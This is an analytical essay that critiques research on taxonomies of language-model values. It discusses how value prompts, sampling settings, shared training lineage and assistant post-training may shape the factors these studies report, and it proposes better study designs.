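
Researchers could test much of this with the answers they already have. They could score different values on different answers, for example equity on half of a respondent's answers and adventure on the other half. No statement could then affect both scores, and any remaining correlation would have to come from something stable in how the respondent answers. They could also randomly shuffle the answers to each question among the respondents to see how much the respondents' averages would differ by chance.

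Neither step deals with near-synonyms. A respondent who always sides with equality will also score high on equity, in either half of the answers, because both scores reflect one disposition. Researchers could drop the closest pairs, as Geng and colleagues did, and check whether the factors remain.

They could also run the same evaluator on a large body of unrelated text, such as news reports and advice columns, and compute the correlations between values there. This baseline would serve the same purpose as the cosines in the illustration. If the same five factors appeared, they would describe the evaluator or the language in general. If the correlations among models' answers differed from the baseline, the differences would be worth explaining.

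*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares the factors in models' answers to workplace surveys with those in people's answers. For a 17-item questionnaire with three factors, the average similarity between the two sets of loadings was 0.859, on a measure where 1 means identical patterns. But random comparisons averaged 0.764 because of the way the questionnaire is built, so the models did better than chance by only 0.095.

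One of Ye and colleagues' results needs a baseline of this kind. They scored 17 models on two different sets of prompts, and each model's value profile on one set correlated with its profile on the other at 0.87 on average. That correlation is evidence of stable dispositions in individual models only if it is clearly higher than the correlation between the profiles of two different models. If nearly all models score high on the same values, different models' profiles would also correlate highly.

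Other controls would require new data. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) shows that the wording of established questionnaire items, including Schwartz's, makes clear what they measure, while scenario-based items are much less transparent. Scenario-based items therefore give a model less opportunity to answer from what it has learned about a value's name.

Better still, researchers could record choices they can measure without value words, such as whether an agent asks before deleting a file or how long it checks its work. If models that score high on Rule-Following under Ye and colleagues' method also asked before deleting files more often, the factor would have support that word meaning can't explain.

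## What counts as an individual when the subjects are models

We would need one score for each model to check whether models that score high on Rule-Following also ask before deleting files. The two main studies instead analysed multiple respondents per model. Biedma and colleagues created 525 respondents from 32 models, and Ye and colleagues created 693 from 33. Psychologists who study people rarely have to decide what counts as a respondent, because each questionnaire normally comes from a different person.

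The choice matters because factor analysis describes how members of a population differ. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that the method needs correlations from a sample of that population, and that even defining the population is "far from straightforward" with language models. The method also assumes that the same loadings hold for every respondent. Two values could easily rise together when the prompt changes but move in opposite directions when the model changes. In that case, no single set of loadings would describe both kinds of variation.

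### Respondents made from sampling settings

A ValueLex respondent is a model at one setting of temperature and top-p. Changing these settings doesn't change the network, so two respondents based on the same network are more like one person interviewed twice than like two people. Each model accounted for about 16 respondents on average.

The best thing about this approach is that the settings don't tell a ValueLex respondent what to care about, so any values in its answers came from the network or from the wording of the questions. Biedma and colleagues wanted a more diverse group of respondents, and a higher temperature does make text more varied.

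Ye and colleagues object that more varied text doesn't mean more varied values, because sampling settings do little to steer a model towards one value or another. Some later evidence supports them. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models the same questionnaire 30 times each at a temperature of 1, and the scores hardly changed from run to run, with correlations of at least 0.965.

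If sampling settings barely change a model's values, the real sample size in ValueLex is closer to 32 than to 525. The settings could also create correlations between value words. A high temperature makes all unusual words more likely, so two rare value words might appear in the same lists only because those lists were generated at a high temperature.

### Respondents made from prompts

Ye and colleagues tested each model under 21 prompts. The first was the ordinary "You are a helpful assistant," and the other 20 were instructions to answer "as an AI assistant that desires" something, such as being ambitious and successful, or obeying all rules and laws.

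Nineteen of these 20 prompts come from a refined version of Schwartz's list. It splits some of his ten values into narrower ones, such as conformity into conformity to rules and conformity to other people's wishes, and adds humility and "face", a concern for one's public image. The remaining prompt is about animal welfare. So 660 of the 693 respondents were instructed to hold a particular value, and only 33 answered as ordinary assistants.

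Ye and colleagues defend the prompts by arguing that they cover the range of possible values as well as anything can, and that public-facing products often assign roles to models. The first point is strong, since models under an ordinary prompt differ very little on most of Schwartz's values. The 33 ordinary respondents would also have been too few, because with 123 values and 33 respondents, at most 32 components can have any variance.

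The second point is weaker. Companies do give their chatbots roles, but a typical role is helping an airline's customers rebook flights. Few companies want an assistant that desires "having the power that money and possessions can bring", yet Ye and colleagues gave the prompt with that desire the same weight as the ordinary prompt.

A more general defence is that the individual is the model together with its prompt. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff et al., 2025), a method in which models judge one another's answers, defines a "model" this way. This is reasonable, because users always encounter a model under some prompt, but it changes what the taxonomy describes. A taxonomy of prompted assistants needs a sample of the prompts that people actually use, while a taxonomy of models needs to separate the models' contribution from that of the prompts. The 693 respondents meet neither requirement.

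Critics can therefore say that the analysis may have recovered the structure of the prompts. Six of the 20 value prompts ask for benevolence, universalism or care for animals, which is much of what Social Responsibility covers. Three ask for self-direction or stimulation, which form one end of Risk-Taking, and five ask for security, tradition or conformity, which form the other. Anyone who read the prompts beforehand could have predicted something like the two largest factors.

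Rationality is harder to explain this way because no model was prompted to be objective or logical. Prompts could still affect it indirectly, if a model told to pursue pleasure gives less evidence for its advice. But of the five factors, Rationality is the most likely to reflect something other than the list of prompts.

### Where the value prompts came from

Ye and colleagues took the idea of these prompts from *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025), which calls them value anchors. Rozen's team, however, wanted to know whether a model's answers in one session could pass for one person's, and whether the answers from many sessions could pass for a human population's. To pass, the answers would have to show the patterns found in people. For example, people who rate power highly seldom rate benevolence highly too.

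In one study, six models answered a 57-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's refined theory of values. Each model answered it 300 times under each of five kinds of prompt, and the whole experiment ran at two temperatures. The plain prompt contained only the instructions. The other four told the model to answer as a person with a certain value, as someone of a given age, gender, occupation and hobby, as a character the model had invented, or as someone with a given name.

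For each model and kind of prompt, the researchers drew a map on which values that correlate lie close together. They compared it with a map based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. The figures below are the sums of squared distances between the two maps at a temperature of 0.7, so a lower figure means a more human-like structure:

| Model | Plain | Value anchor | Age, job and hobby | Invented character | Name |
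|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

No model came close to the human structure with the plain prompt, but all of them did with value anchors, for which Rozen and colleagues report correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with the human pattern. Anchors weren't always necessary, though. Gemma 2 27B did slightly better when the prompt gave it an age, a job and a hobby instead, and GPT-4 did just as well with invented characters.

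Comparing temperatures supports the case against counting ValueLex's respondents as individuals. With value anchors, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed the fit by no more than 0.02 for any model. Under the plain prompt, the fit sometimes changed a lot, but Rozen and colleagues found minimal variation among the answers, so the maps from that prompt may be mostly noise. At a temperature of 0, Gemma 2 27B gave some values the same score every time, so the correlations were undefined.

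Rozen and colleagues also found that the anchored value scored highest, its neighbours on Schwartz's circle scored nearly as high, and scores fell with distance around the circle. For five of the six models, the pattern followed a sine curve.

A little trigonometry shows what this does to the correlations. Suppose that 19 values lie at equal distances around a circle, with value *i* at angle *θ*ᵢ. A prompt anchored at angle *φ* gives each value a score that depends only on its distance from the anchor:

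score on value *i* = cos(*θ*ᵢ − *φ*)

Now let a single model answer under all 19 anchors. Each value's scores average zero and have a variance of ½, and the average product of the scores on two values is ½ cos(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ). Dividing the second by the first gives the correlation:

*r*(*i*, *j*) = cos(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ)

Neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle correlate at 0.95, values a quarter of the way round at about zero, and values on opposite sides at −0.99. This perfect circle comes from a single network that never changed. Adding 32 more models that respond in the same way would bring the number of respondents to 627 and leave the correlations exactly the same.

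Rozen and colleagues conclude that models implicitly understand how human values are related. Their results support this, but the models could all share that understanding without differing in their own values. It is also odd to look for a structure peculiar to models using prompts that Rozen's team had found best at making models resemble people.

### When prompts outweigh models

Real data contain differences among models as well as among prompts, and the overall correlation mixes the two. An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose that a study measures confidence and diligence, and that each score is a sum of three independent parts:

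score = effect of the prompt + effect of the model + noise

For both values, prompts supply 60 per cent of the variance, models supply 20 per cent, and noise supplies the rest. Prompts that raise confidence nearly always raise diligence too, so the prompt effects correlate at 0.9. But the more confident models tend to be less diligent, so the model effects correlate at −0.5. The noise is uncorrelated. Each part contributes its share of the variance times its own correlation:

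*r* = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0 = 0.44

A researcher who saw only this figure would put confidence and diligence on the same factor, although between models the two values conflict.

A study in which every model receives every prompt can avoid this mistake by averaging each model's scores over all 21 prompts. The prompt effects are then the same for every model, so they can't produce any correlation, and the variance of the noise falls to a twenty-first of its former value. Averaging each prompt's scores over all 33 models isolates the prompt effects in the same way.

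| What we correlate | Correlation between confidence and diligence |
|---|---|
| All 693 respondents | 0.44 |
| The 33 model averages | −0.48 |
| The 21 prompt averages | 0.89 |

Ye and colleagues already have data of this form, so they could do the calculation without collecting more. The result would be imprecise, since even if the 33 models were independent, the 95 per cent interval around a correlation of −0.48 would run from about −0.71 to −0.16. But it would show whether Risk-Taking, for instance, varies among models or only among prompts.

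The shares in the example are invented, but Chang and colleagues measured comparable ones. They combined five models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, with five personas: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. All 25 combinations judged one another's answers against a written set of values, and the researchers gave each combination one score based on these judgements. The persona accounted for 79 per cent of the variance in these scores and the model for 21 per cent.

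Chang and colleagues take the 21 per cent as a sign that models have dispositions that persist across prompts, which would support studying models as individuals. But the two shares add up to 100 per cent, leaving nothing for noise, so the models' share may be too high. The split also depends on the personas. More extreme ones would raise the prompts' share, and Ye and colleagues chose their prompts to cover as wide a range of values as possible.

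### Values with and without an instruction

Prompted respondents would be less of a problem if a model told to hold a value behaved just like one that already held it. Han and colleagues tested this, mainly in a small Qwen model, by extracting two directions for each of Schwartz's ten values. They extracted the intrinsic direction from answers the model wrote without any instruction about values, and the prompted direction from answers it wrote when instructed to prioritise the value.

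The two versions overlap only partly. The shared part seems to carry the meaning of the value, because only that part reproduces the order of Schwartz's circle. This suggests that Ye and colleagues' prompts act on values and don't merely make models repeat certain words.

But a value prompt also seems to make a model follow instructions better in general, as well as changing its values. When Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one, the ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.476. Adding their common direction to a model's activations made it better at following unrelated instructions, such as which grammatical gender to use in a translation.

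Pooling prompted respondents from different models could distort the results, because some models follow instructions more closely than others. A model that follows them very closely will shift its answers a long way towards whichever value the prompt names, so its scores will vary more across the 20 prompts and have more influence on the correlations. The correlations would then reflect the structure of the prompts, mostly because of the models that follow instructions best.

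The researchers also removed from each direction whatever it had in common with the other, and tested how well the remainder could still push a model towards a value. The figures are average increases in score across five languages:

| | Whole direction | After removing the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic, questionnaire (6-point scale) | 1.74 | 0.47 |
| Prompted, questionnaire (6-point scale) | 2.21 | 1.62 |
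| Intrinsic, free text (10-point scale) | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Prompted, free text (10-point scale) | 1.04 | 0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the prompted direction kept most of its effect, while the intrinsic one lost most of it. With free text, both lost about half. Ye and colleagues score free text, so the questionnaire contrast may matter less for them than a difference in vocabulary. When the researchers used the prompted direction for achievement, the answers frequently contained "achievement", "growth" and "goals", whereas with the intrinsic direction the frequent words were "work", "project" and "high". An evaluator model would probably recognise a value more easily in the first kind of answer.

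### How different the models are

Without the value prompts, the only subjects would be the models, which may not differ enough to support a taxonomy. Seven of Ye and colleagues' 33 models are Qwen1.5 models of different sizes. Another seven were developed from Llama 2 base models: Llama 2's own chat version, two Vicuna models, and four Tulu 2 models, two of which are further-trained versions of the other two.

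A psychologist who sampled 33 people from a few large families would worry about mistaking a family habit for a general human trait. Similarly, if the seven Qwen models are all prudent and unadventurous, they will lower the correlation between prudence and adventure, even though that pattern reflects only one company's choices.

Even models from different companies give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, and used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were. The average similarity for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases when asked to describe a line of phone cases, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

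These figures need a baseline, because any two answers to the same request will have a good deal in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, about the lower end of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models. Some excess similarity remained, since pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study were two to three times as likely to exceed 0.8 as these baseline pairs. Neither team measured how similar people's answers would be.

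Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers compared time to a river. But 132 answers, mostly from five of the models, offered several metaphors to choose from. Models can therefore produce similar content and still behave differently towards a user. Factor analysis can use even small differences of this kind if they are consistent.

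*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* suggests that models may differ in only a few ways. The dominant dimension in its questionnaire data explained 47.1 per cent of the variance. Some of the differences may not reflect the models' character at all. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) separated the traits of 56 models from their response bias on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, and concluded that the profiles were largely produced by the way they were measured.

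### A design that would answer the objection

A better study would use many independently trained models and treat each one as a single respondent. The models would answer under their default prompts, or under a varied set of ordinary ones. The researchers would analyse the correlations between models separately from the correlations between prompts. Social scientists call this multilevel factor analysis and already use it to study pupils in schools, where scores in two subjects may be correlated within each school but not across schools.

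Other researchers have worked out how to measure the separate sources of variation. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses three standard deviations for each survey question:

- **Sampling:** how much one model's answers vary over ten random seeds with the same prompt
- **Prompt:** how much one model's answers vary over 30 versions of the prompt at a temperature of 0
- **Model:** how much the models' average answers differ from one another

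*The Unsampled Truth* (2026) goes further and divides the variation due to prompts among the prompt's components. It tests each model on 3,125 combinations for every questionnaire item. The share of a component, such as the persona, is the part of the variation that disappears when we compare only prompts with the same version of that component:

share = (total variation − variation within versions) ÷ total variation

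The components include different wordings of the same persona. Ye and colleagues used only one wording for each value, so they can't separate the effect of a value from the effect of its wording.

The hardest requirement to meet is the number of models. In one of their analyses, Ye and colleagues aim for at least five data points per variable. For 123 values, this rule would require 615 models, far more than anyone could find with separate origins. Researchers could instead merge the values into clusters before the analysis, as Goldberg did with trait adjectives. With 20 clusters, the same rule would require 100 models.

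Contreras comes closest to this design, but studies behavioural traits rather than values and starts from 240 questionnaire items instead of a lexicon. The 25 models came from 17 developers and answered under a minimal prompt. Contreras weighted the repeated runs so that each model counted once, and found five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

The factors hardly changed when Contreras reran the analysis on the 25 model averages. Leaving out one developer at a time also made little difference, except that without OpenAI's four models, the similarity between the old and new loadings for verbosity fell to 0.611, where 1 means the same pattern. The verbosity factor depends heavily on one company's models, which illustrates why shared descent matters.

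Stable factors did not mean that the models' behavior matched their self-descriptions. Contreras had 151 people rate samples of the models' answers to ordinary requests, and these ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at only 0.09 on average. A study of values with this design should therefore score models' responses to ordinary prompts rather than their self-reports. If Risk-Taking appeared among the averages of 100 such models, and still appeared when any one developer's models were removed, the objection about prompts would no longer apply to it.

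## The objection that the taxonomy describes assistant training

A sample of 100 independently trained models would still consist of assistants. Developers train assistants to be helpful, accurate and unbiased and to keep private information confidential, and words for these qualities make up much of the ValueLex lexicon. A critic can therefore argue that the taxonomy summarises developers' instructions and example answers, and that anyone could have written a similar list from a company's published principles.

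This objection is stronger against a lexicon than against factors derived from scores. A value that every developer trained to the same level would drop out of Ye and colleagues' analysis, so their factors must come from something that varies between models, perhaps because some developers train it harder than others. ValueLex does not exclude such uniformly trained values, because Biedma and colleagues counted which words appear in the same answers. If the example answers used in training often mention fairness, transparency and accountability together, models will list them together even if all models are equally fair. All three words are in ValueLex's Integrity dimension.

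### What base models list

Biedma and colleagues ran the most direct test of the objection by repeating their procedure on base models alone. Seven of their 32 models were base models: two versions of Llama 2, two of Baichuan, two small GPT-3 models and Google's PaLM 2. They varied the sampling settings to get 183 respondents from these seven.

| | Base models only | Main analysis |
|---|---|---|
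| Respondents | 183 | 525 |
| Words collected | 11,652 | 43,884 |
| Distinct terms | 564 | 197 |
| Dimensions | Four: change, conservation, transcendence, enhancement | Three: Competence, Character, Integrity |
| Typical terms | religion, family, leisure, money, marriage, loyalty | accuracy, professionalism, unbiased, factual, user-friendly |

The four dimensions on the left are close to the four regions of Schwartz's circle. When asked to list its values, a Llama base model gave family, cherish, happiness, work, money, health, faith, religion and friends. Tulu 2 gave confidentiality, competence, integrity, objectivity and respect. Tulu 2 is a Llama 2 base model with further training, so most of this contrast probably comes from that training.

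Biedma and colleagues accept much of the objection. They write that the values of language models "reflect explicit human expectations", and they take the comparison as evidence that developers can steer a model's values. But this is hard to reconcile with their reason for using the lexical hypothesis, that models get their values from text in which people have already named those values. Base models fit that description best, and they produced something like the human list. The part of the taxonomy that looks peculiar to machines appeared only after companies had trained models to be assistants.

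The base models' list may not describe the base models either. After "List your values", a base model is likely to continue with whatever a person would write on a worksheet. When prompted to complete a sentence beginning with "I", the Llama 2 base model produced a forum post about upgrading a computer's memory, which clearly didn't describe the model. Base models also scored about neutral on the sentence completion test. So the comparison may only be between the values people tend to write down and the values developers teach assistants to write down.

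### Whether the tuned vocabulary is narrower

Biedma and colleagues also report that base models used a far more varied vocabulary, with 564 distinct terms against 197. The second number is hard to interpret. One of their figures presents the three-dimensional taxonomy as the result for all the models, in which case the full lexicon should contain at least the base models' 564 terms. Their appendix instead attributes the 197 terms to post-trained models, but Ye and colleagues, who reused the ValueLex data, count 745 distinct values from its fine-tuned models.

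| Count | Words | Distinct terms | Words per distinct term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, Biedma and colleagues | 11,652 | 564 | 21 |
| Main analysis, Biedma and colleagues | 43,884 | 197 | 223 |
| Fine-tuned models, Ye and colleagues | 5,151 | 745 | 7 |

Post-training made models about ten times as repetitive if we compare the first two rows, but about a third as repetitive as before if we compare the first and third. Biedma and colleagues may have merged related words before arriving at 197, and the 5,151 words may come from a list that already left out many repeats. Either would explain the gap, but would also mean that the figures don't measure the same thing.

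The sample sizes also differ, and larger samples contain more distinct words but fewer per word collected. Linguists often approximate this growth with a power law:

*V* = *K* × *n*^*β*

Here *V* is the number of distinct words in a sample of *n* words, and *K* and *β* depend on the text. If we assume for illustration that *β* is 0.5, the base models would have produced about 564 × √(43,884 ÷ 11,652) ≈ 1,095 distinct terms in a sample as large as the main one, and about 375 in a sample of 5,151. The tuned models' 197 terms in the main sample would then be far fewer than expected, and their 745 terms in the smaller sample would be about twice the expected number. Settling this would require equally large random samples of answers from both groups, cleaned by the same rules. Until then the claim of a narrower vocabulary is unproven, although the difference between "faith" and "confidentiality"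 doesn't depend on it.

Ye and colleagues can't test this objection because they used only instruction-tuned models, which they considered more important for public-facing products. Their factors do contain a good deal of assistant vocabulary. "Unbiased", "accessibility", "user-centered" and "transparency" all load on Social Responsibility, with loadings between 0.70 and 0.78, so they are grouped with equity and empathy instead of forming a separate professional dimension.

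They also calculated which end of each factor better matches the answers that people chose in a set of human preference data. The high end matched better for four factors, and the low end matched better for Risk-Taking. If the factors partly measured how thoroughly each model had been trained as an assistant, we would expect feedback to favour one end of every factor. But we would also expect this if people simply like responsible and sensible advice.

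### Following values through post-training

Comparing whole models before and after training can't show which part of training changed them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and tested them at intervals during training with 550 questions about 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive of the topic, opposed to it or neutral.

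Most of the change came in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. The researchers compared two collections of examples. WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, while Alpaca contains tasks and answers that a model generated. On immigration, training on WildChat raised a small Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, within the first tenth of the training. Training on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The examples leaned the same way, as 72.3 per cent of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67 per cent of Alpaca's were supportive.

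The next stage usually trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Bhatia and colleagues describe its effect as minimal, which is a little too strong, since one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. They attribute the generally small effect to the pairs, whose answers differ mostly in style. When they made pairs whose answers took opposite sides, one common method changed the models' stances considerably.

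These results affect Ye and colleagues' Rationality factor, which looked most like a discovery about machines, because neutrality is one of its only four values. If a model's neutrality depends on whether its developers trained it on data like WildChat or Alpaca, then differences in Rationality between models may partly reflect the example answers in their training data. This is a guess, because a neutral stance on immigration isn't the same as valuing neutrality, and the two studies used different evaluators. But researchers could check it on small models whose training data are public.

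A model can also end up with a stronger leaning than its examples have. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans. They trained three base models on mixtures in which between 0 and 100 per cent of the answers came from the first group, and then calculated

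agreement = *n*₁ ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ count the questions on which the model sides with each group. Suppose that 70 per cent of the examples give the Democratic answer, and that the trained model sides with Democrats on 85 questions and with Republicans on 15. Agreement is then 0.85, so training has amplified the imbalance by 0.15. These numbers are invented, but Liu and colleagues found amplification with every model and every sequence of training methods they tried, on questions that the training covered. It largely went away when the models reasoned before answering. On questions that the training didn't cover, the models also shifted towards the group with more examples, though less strongly.

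However, post-training acts on structure that pretraining has already produced. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that activations in all seven base models it examined distinguished moral language relating to each of five concerns, although the weakest separations may have been only slightly better than chance. Post-training strengthened or weakened this structure in ways that depended on the model family. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* reports that Llama and Gemma reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters still differ in their leanings towards agency and communion, though enough preference data narrows the gap.

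In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) further trained copies of one Llama 3 base model on 11 different mixtures of plain text, such as legal or literary writing. The copies got different scores on a Big Five questionnaire, and those whose mixtures contained more commands scored higher on extraversion. Questionnaire scores are poor evidence of what a model does, but no developer had specified what these copies should value.

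The objection is right that much of the taxonomy's vocabulary comes from assistant training, but developers did not write the whole structure. Assistant training seems to select from human categories the base model already has and make some of them much more prominent.

### Values in real conversations

Huang and colleagues' study of Claude's conversations offers another check, because users rather than researchers asked the questions. Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest, and Huang and colleagues note that many of the values they found fit these headings. They place "user enablement" under helpfulness, "child safety" under harmlessness and "epistemic humility" under honesty.

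The commonest values could come from a job description:

| Value | Share of conversations in which Claude expressed it |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% |
| Professionalism | 22.9% |
| Transparency | 17.4% |
| Clarity | 16.6% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% |

The most common value among users, authenticity, appeared in only 3.8 per cent of conversations. Part of this contrast comes from the method, because the researchers recorded users' values only when users stated them outright, whereas they also inferred Claude's values from what it did.

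Transparency, helpfulness and thoroughness also varied least from task to task. Three quarters of the other values each made up less than 0.04 per cent of occurrences. Many of these rare values belonged to particular subjects, such as "healthy boundaries" in advice about relationships and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Training aims can explain the common values fairly well, but many of the rare ones depend on what users bring up. Ye and colleagues' filter, which kept the more frequent of two similar terms, would tend to preserve the common values.

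The families that Huang and colleagues found can be matched with the lexical dimensions, at least roughly and by meaning:

| Real conversations | ValueLex | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | Competence | Rule-Following (efficiency, timeliness), Self-Competence |
| Epistemic | Competence (accuracy, factual) | Rationality |
| Social | Character | Social Responsibility |
| Protective | Integrity (confidentiality) | Rule-Following (legality), low Risk-Taking (safety) |
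| Personal | No clear match | Risk-Taking (creativity, pleasure) |

Risk-Taking is the second-largest factor in Ye and colleagues' study, but it matches only parts of two families here. The value prompts probably explain this, since users seldom ask for an assistant that craves excitement. The other matches are fairly good, but they are weak evidence against the objection because all three studies relied mainly on assistants, and similar training would produce similar categories.

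Huang and colleagues found some values that Anthropic didn't intend, such as "dominance" and "amorality", and traced them to possible attempts by users to get round Claude's safeguards. So a list drawn from real conversations can contain more than the developer's aims. It can also exaggerate those aims. They acknowledge that the Claude model they used for labelling may have been more likely to label values as helpfulness because of its own training.

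*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) used 48 of the taxonomy's values to classify models' arguments about who was at fault in a dispute. It warns that the taxonomy covers values people favour, as they appeared in assistant-style chats with one family of models.

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* later repeated the exercise on newer models. According to The Decoder, the researchers analysed 309,815 conversations from two weeks in May 2026 and reduced hundreds of value concepts to four dimensions. This is closer to a psycholexical study than the earlier grouping by meaning, because it looks at which values appear together in conversations. The researchers found systematic differences among Claude models and among languages, but the four dimensions accounted for only about 15 per cent of the variation that remained after controlling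 for the task, the topic and the user's values.

The concepts, however, seem to come from the old list. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) describes how the team condensed the roughly 3,000 values from 2025 into 339 clusters, then looked for these in conversations with three newer models. If the newer models had developed a value that the older ones lacked, the study would have had no label for it.

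Training experiments are also starting to use the old list. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) turns about 266 clusters of values from real assistant conversations into short definitions. The researchers can insert these into prompts that make one value an assistant's highest priority, or into statements about which answers to prefer. If developers trained products this way, a later lexical study would find the same categories again, but this would be little evidence that the categories had been right.

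### Whether base models are still a clean comparison

Repeating the base-model comparison today would raise a problem that hardly existed for Llama 2, whose pretraining text Meta gathered before ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022. Since then, people have posted huge numbers of assistants' answers online, along with news articles about assistants and companies' statements about how their assistants should behave. For a base model trained on such text, "accuracy, fairness and transparency" is a natural continuation of a question about a language model's values.

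Text of this kind can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which pretraining text about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent, although later post-training weakened the effect. Some researchers also propose adding values in "mid-training", a stage between general pretraining and post-training. A base model may therefore already have been trained in how to be an assistant.

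Filtering out answers that express opinions might not be enough. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models, including some from other families, on the output of models with learned preferences. The tasks contained no explicit opinion questions, but the preferences still carried over. Web text is a much more diluted source than the output of a single teacher, so the effect there may be far weaker.

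If a new comparison found that recent base models list the same values as assistants, it could mean that post-training matters less than Biedma and colleagues' comparison suggests, or that assistant training has in effect begun earlier. A large difference would still be informative. A cleaner experiment would train two small models on the same text, except that one model's copy would leave out assistants' answers and discussions of assistants. Both models would then be asked questions that don't mention language models.

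### Whether trained values are the model's own

Defenders can accept nearly all of this and reply that people's values are taught too. A woman who learned honesty from her parents is still honest if she tells the truth when lying would benefit her. By the same standard, a value belongs to a model if it guides what the model does across situations and persists under pressure, wherever it came from.

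Liu and colleagues tried several ways of pushing models off their preferred answers, and their results suggest that some trained preferences persist. In one set of tests, an intervention called "override" changed 2 per cent of answers in models that favoured Republican answers after both the first and last stages of training. It changed 10 per cent in models that were neutral after the first stage and favoured Republican answers after the last. The figure was 39 per cent for models that went from neutral to favouring Democratic answers, so training history isn't the only factor. Still, a preference that survives 98 per cent of these attempts is more than a phrase the model has learned to repeat.

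The reply works for individual values but is a weaker defence of the taxonomy. The people in a lexical study had thousands of different upbringings, so no single curriculum could account for the differences among them. Models' training comes from far fewer sources, and developers sometimes train one model on another's output, as when they use GPT-3.5's answers in WildChat to train a Llama model. Similarly, a psychologist who surveyed cabin crew during a flight would find that they value safety, courtesy and composure. Even if the crew were sincere, a taxonomy built from their answers would mostly describe what their job requires.

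Ye and colleagues' reason for leaving out base models suggests another reply, that we need to describe assistants because they are what companies deploy. This is a good reason to study assistants, and it would justify a taxonomy of their values as of 2024, but not calling the result the value system of language models. The taxonomy's usefulness also depends on what it adds to developers' own documents, which are an easier source for the developers' aims.

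The best reply is therefore that training produces dispositions nobody specified. Anthropic itself writes that it can't be certain a model will stick to its preferred values. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks for good judgement instead of a fixed set of correct values, so nobody could derive a complete list of values from it. The two collections of training examples in Bhatia and colleagues' study taught models different stances on immigration, although the collections' makers mainly wanted models to follow instructions. *Helpfulness Hurts* reports that training for helpfulness weakened a concern for animals that researchers had instilled earlier, while training on code preserved it.

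These cases show that there is something to discover, but the existing taxonomies are not good tools for discovering it. None of the values in Ye and colleagues' five factors mentions animals, so a model could lose its concern for them without any obvious change in its profile. A much longer list may not be enough either. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* uses 43,960 questions, each of which lets a model express two of 3,302 values from Huang and colleagues' list. The resulting rankings only sometimes predicted what models did on other questions.

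Another worry is that such a taxonomy will become outdated. Liu and colleagues started from 11 versions of a Llama model whose agreement with Democratic answers ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, on a mixture containing between 40 and 60 per cent Democratic answers, could bring each version to an even balance. No human population changes its values so completely or so fast. But the categories can remain useful when scores change. People could all become more adventurous and still differ in how adventurous they are. A taxonomy becomes outdated when models start to differ in ways it doesn't cover, or stop differing in the ways it describes.

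### The new Model Spec as a test

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* sets out five values: faithfulness to human intent (the foundation), harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

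A dated change in one company's aims is useful because the two sides expect different things from models trained after it:

| | If the taxonomy summarises training aims | If it captures more general dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicon | Terms for faithfulness and human agency become more common in OpenAI's models than in other companies' | OpenAI's vocabulary changes no more than other companies' |
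| Groupings | New factors follow the five headings | The old factors return |
| Risk-Taking | Shrinks or disappears, since it isn't one of the five | Still separates models |

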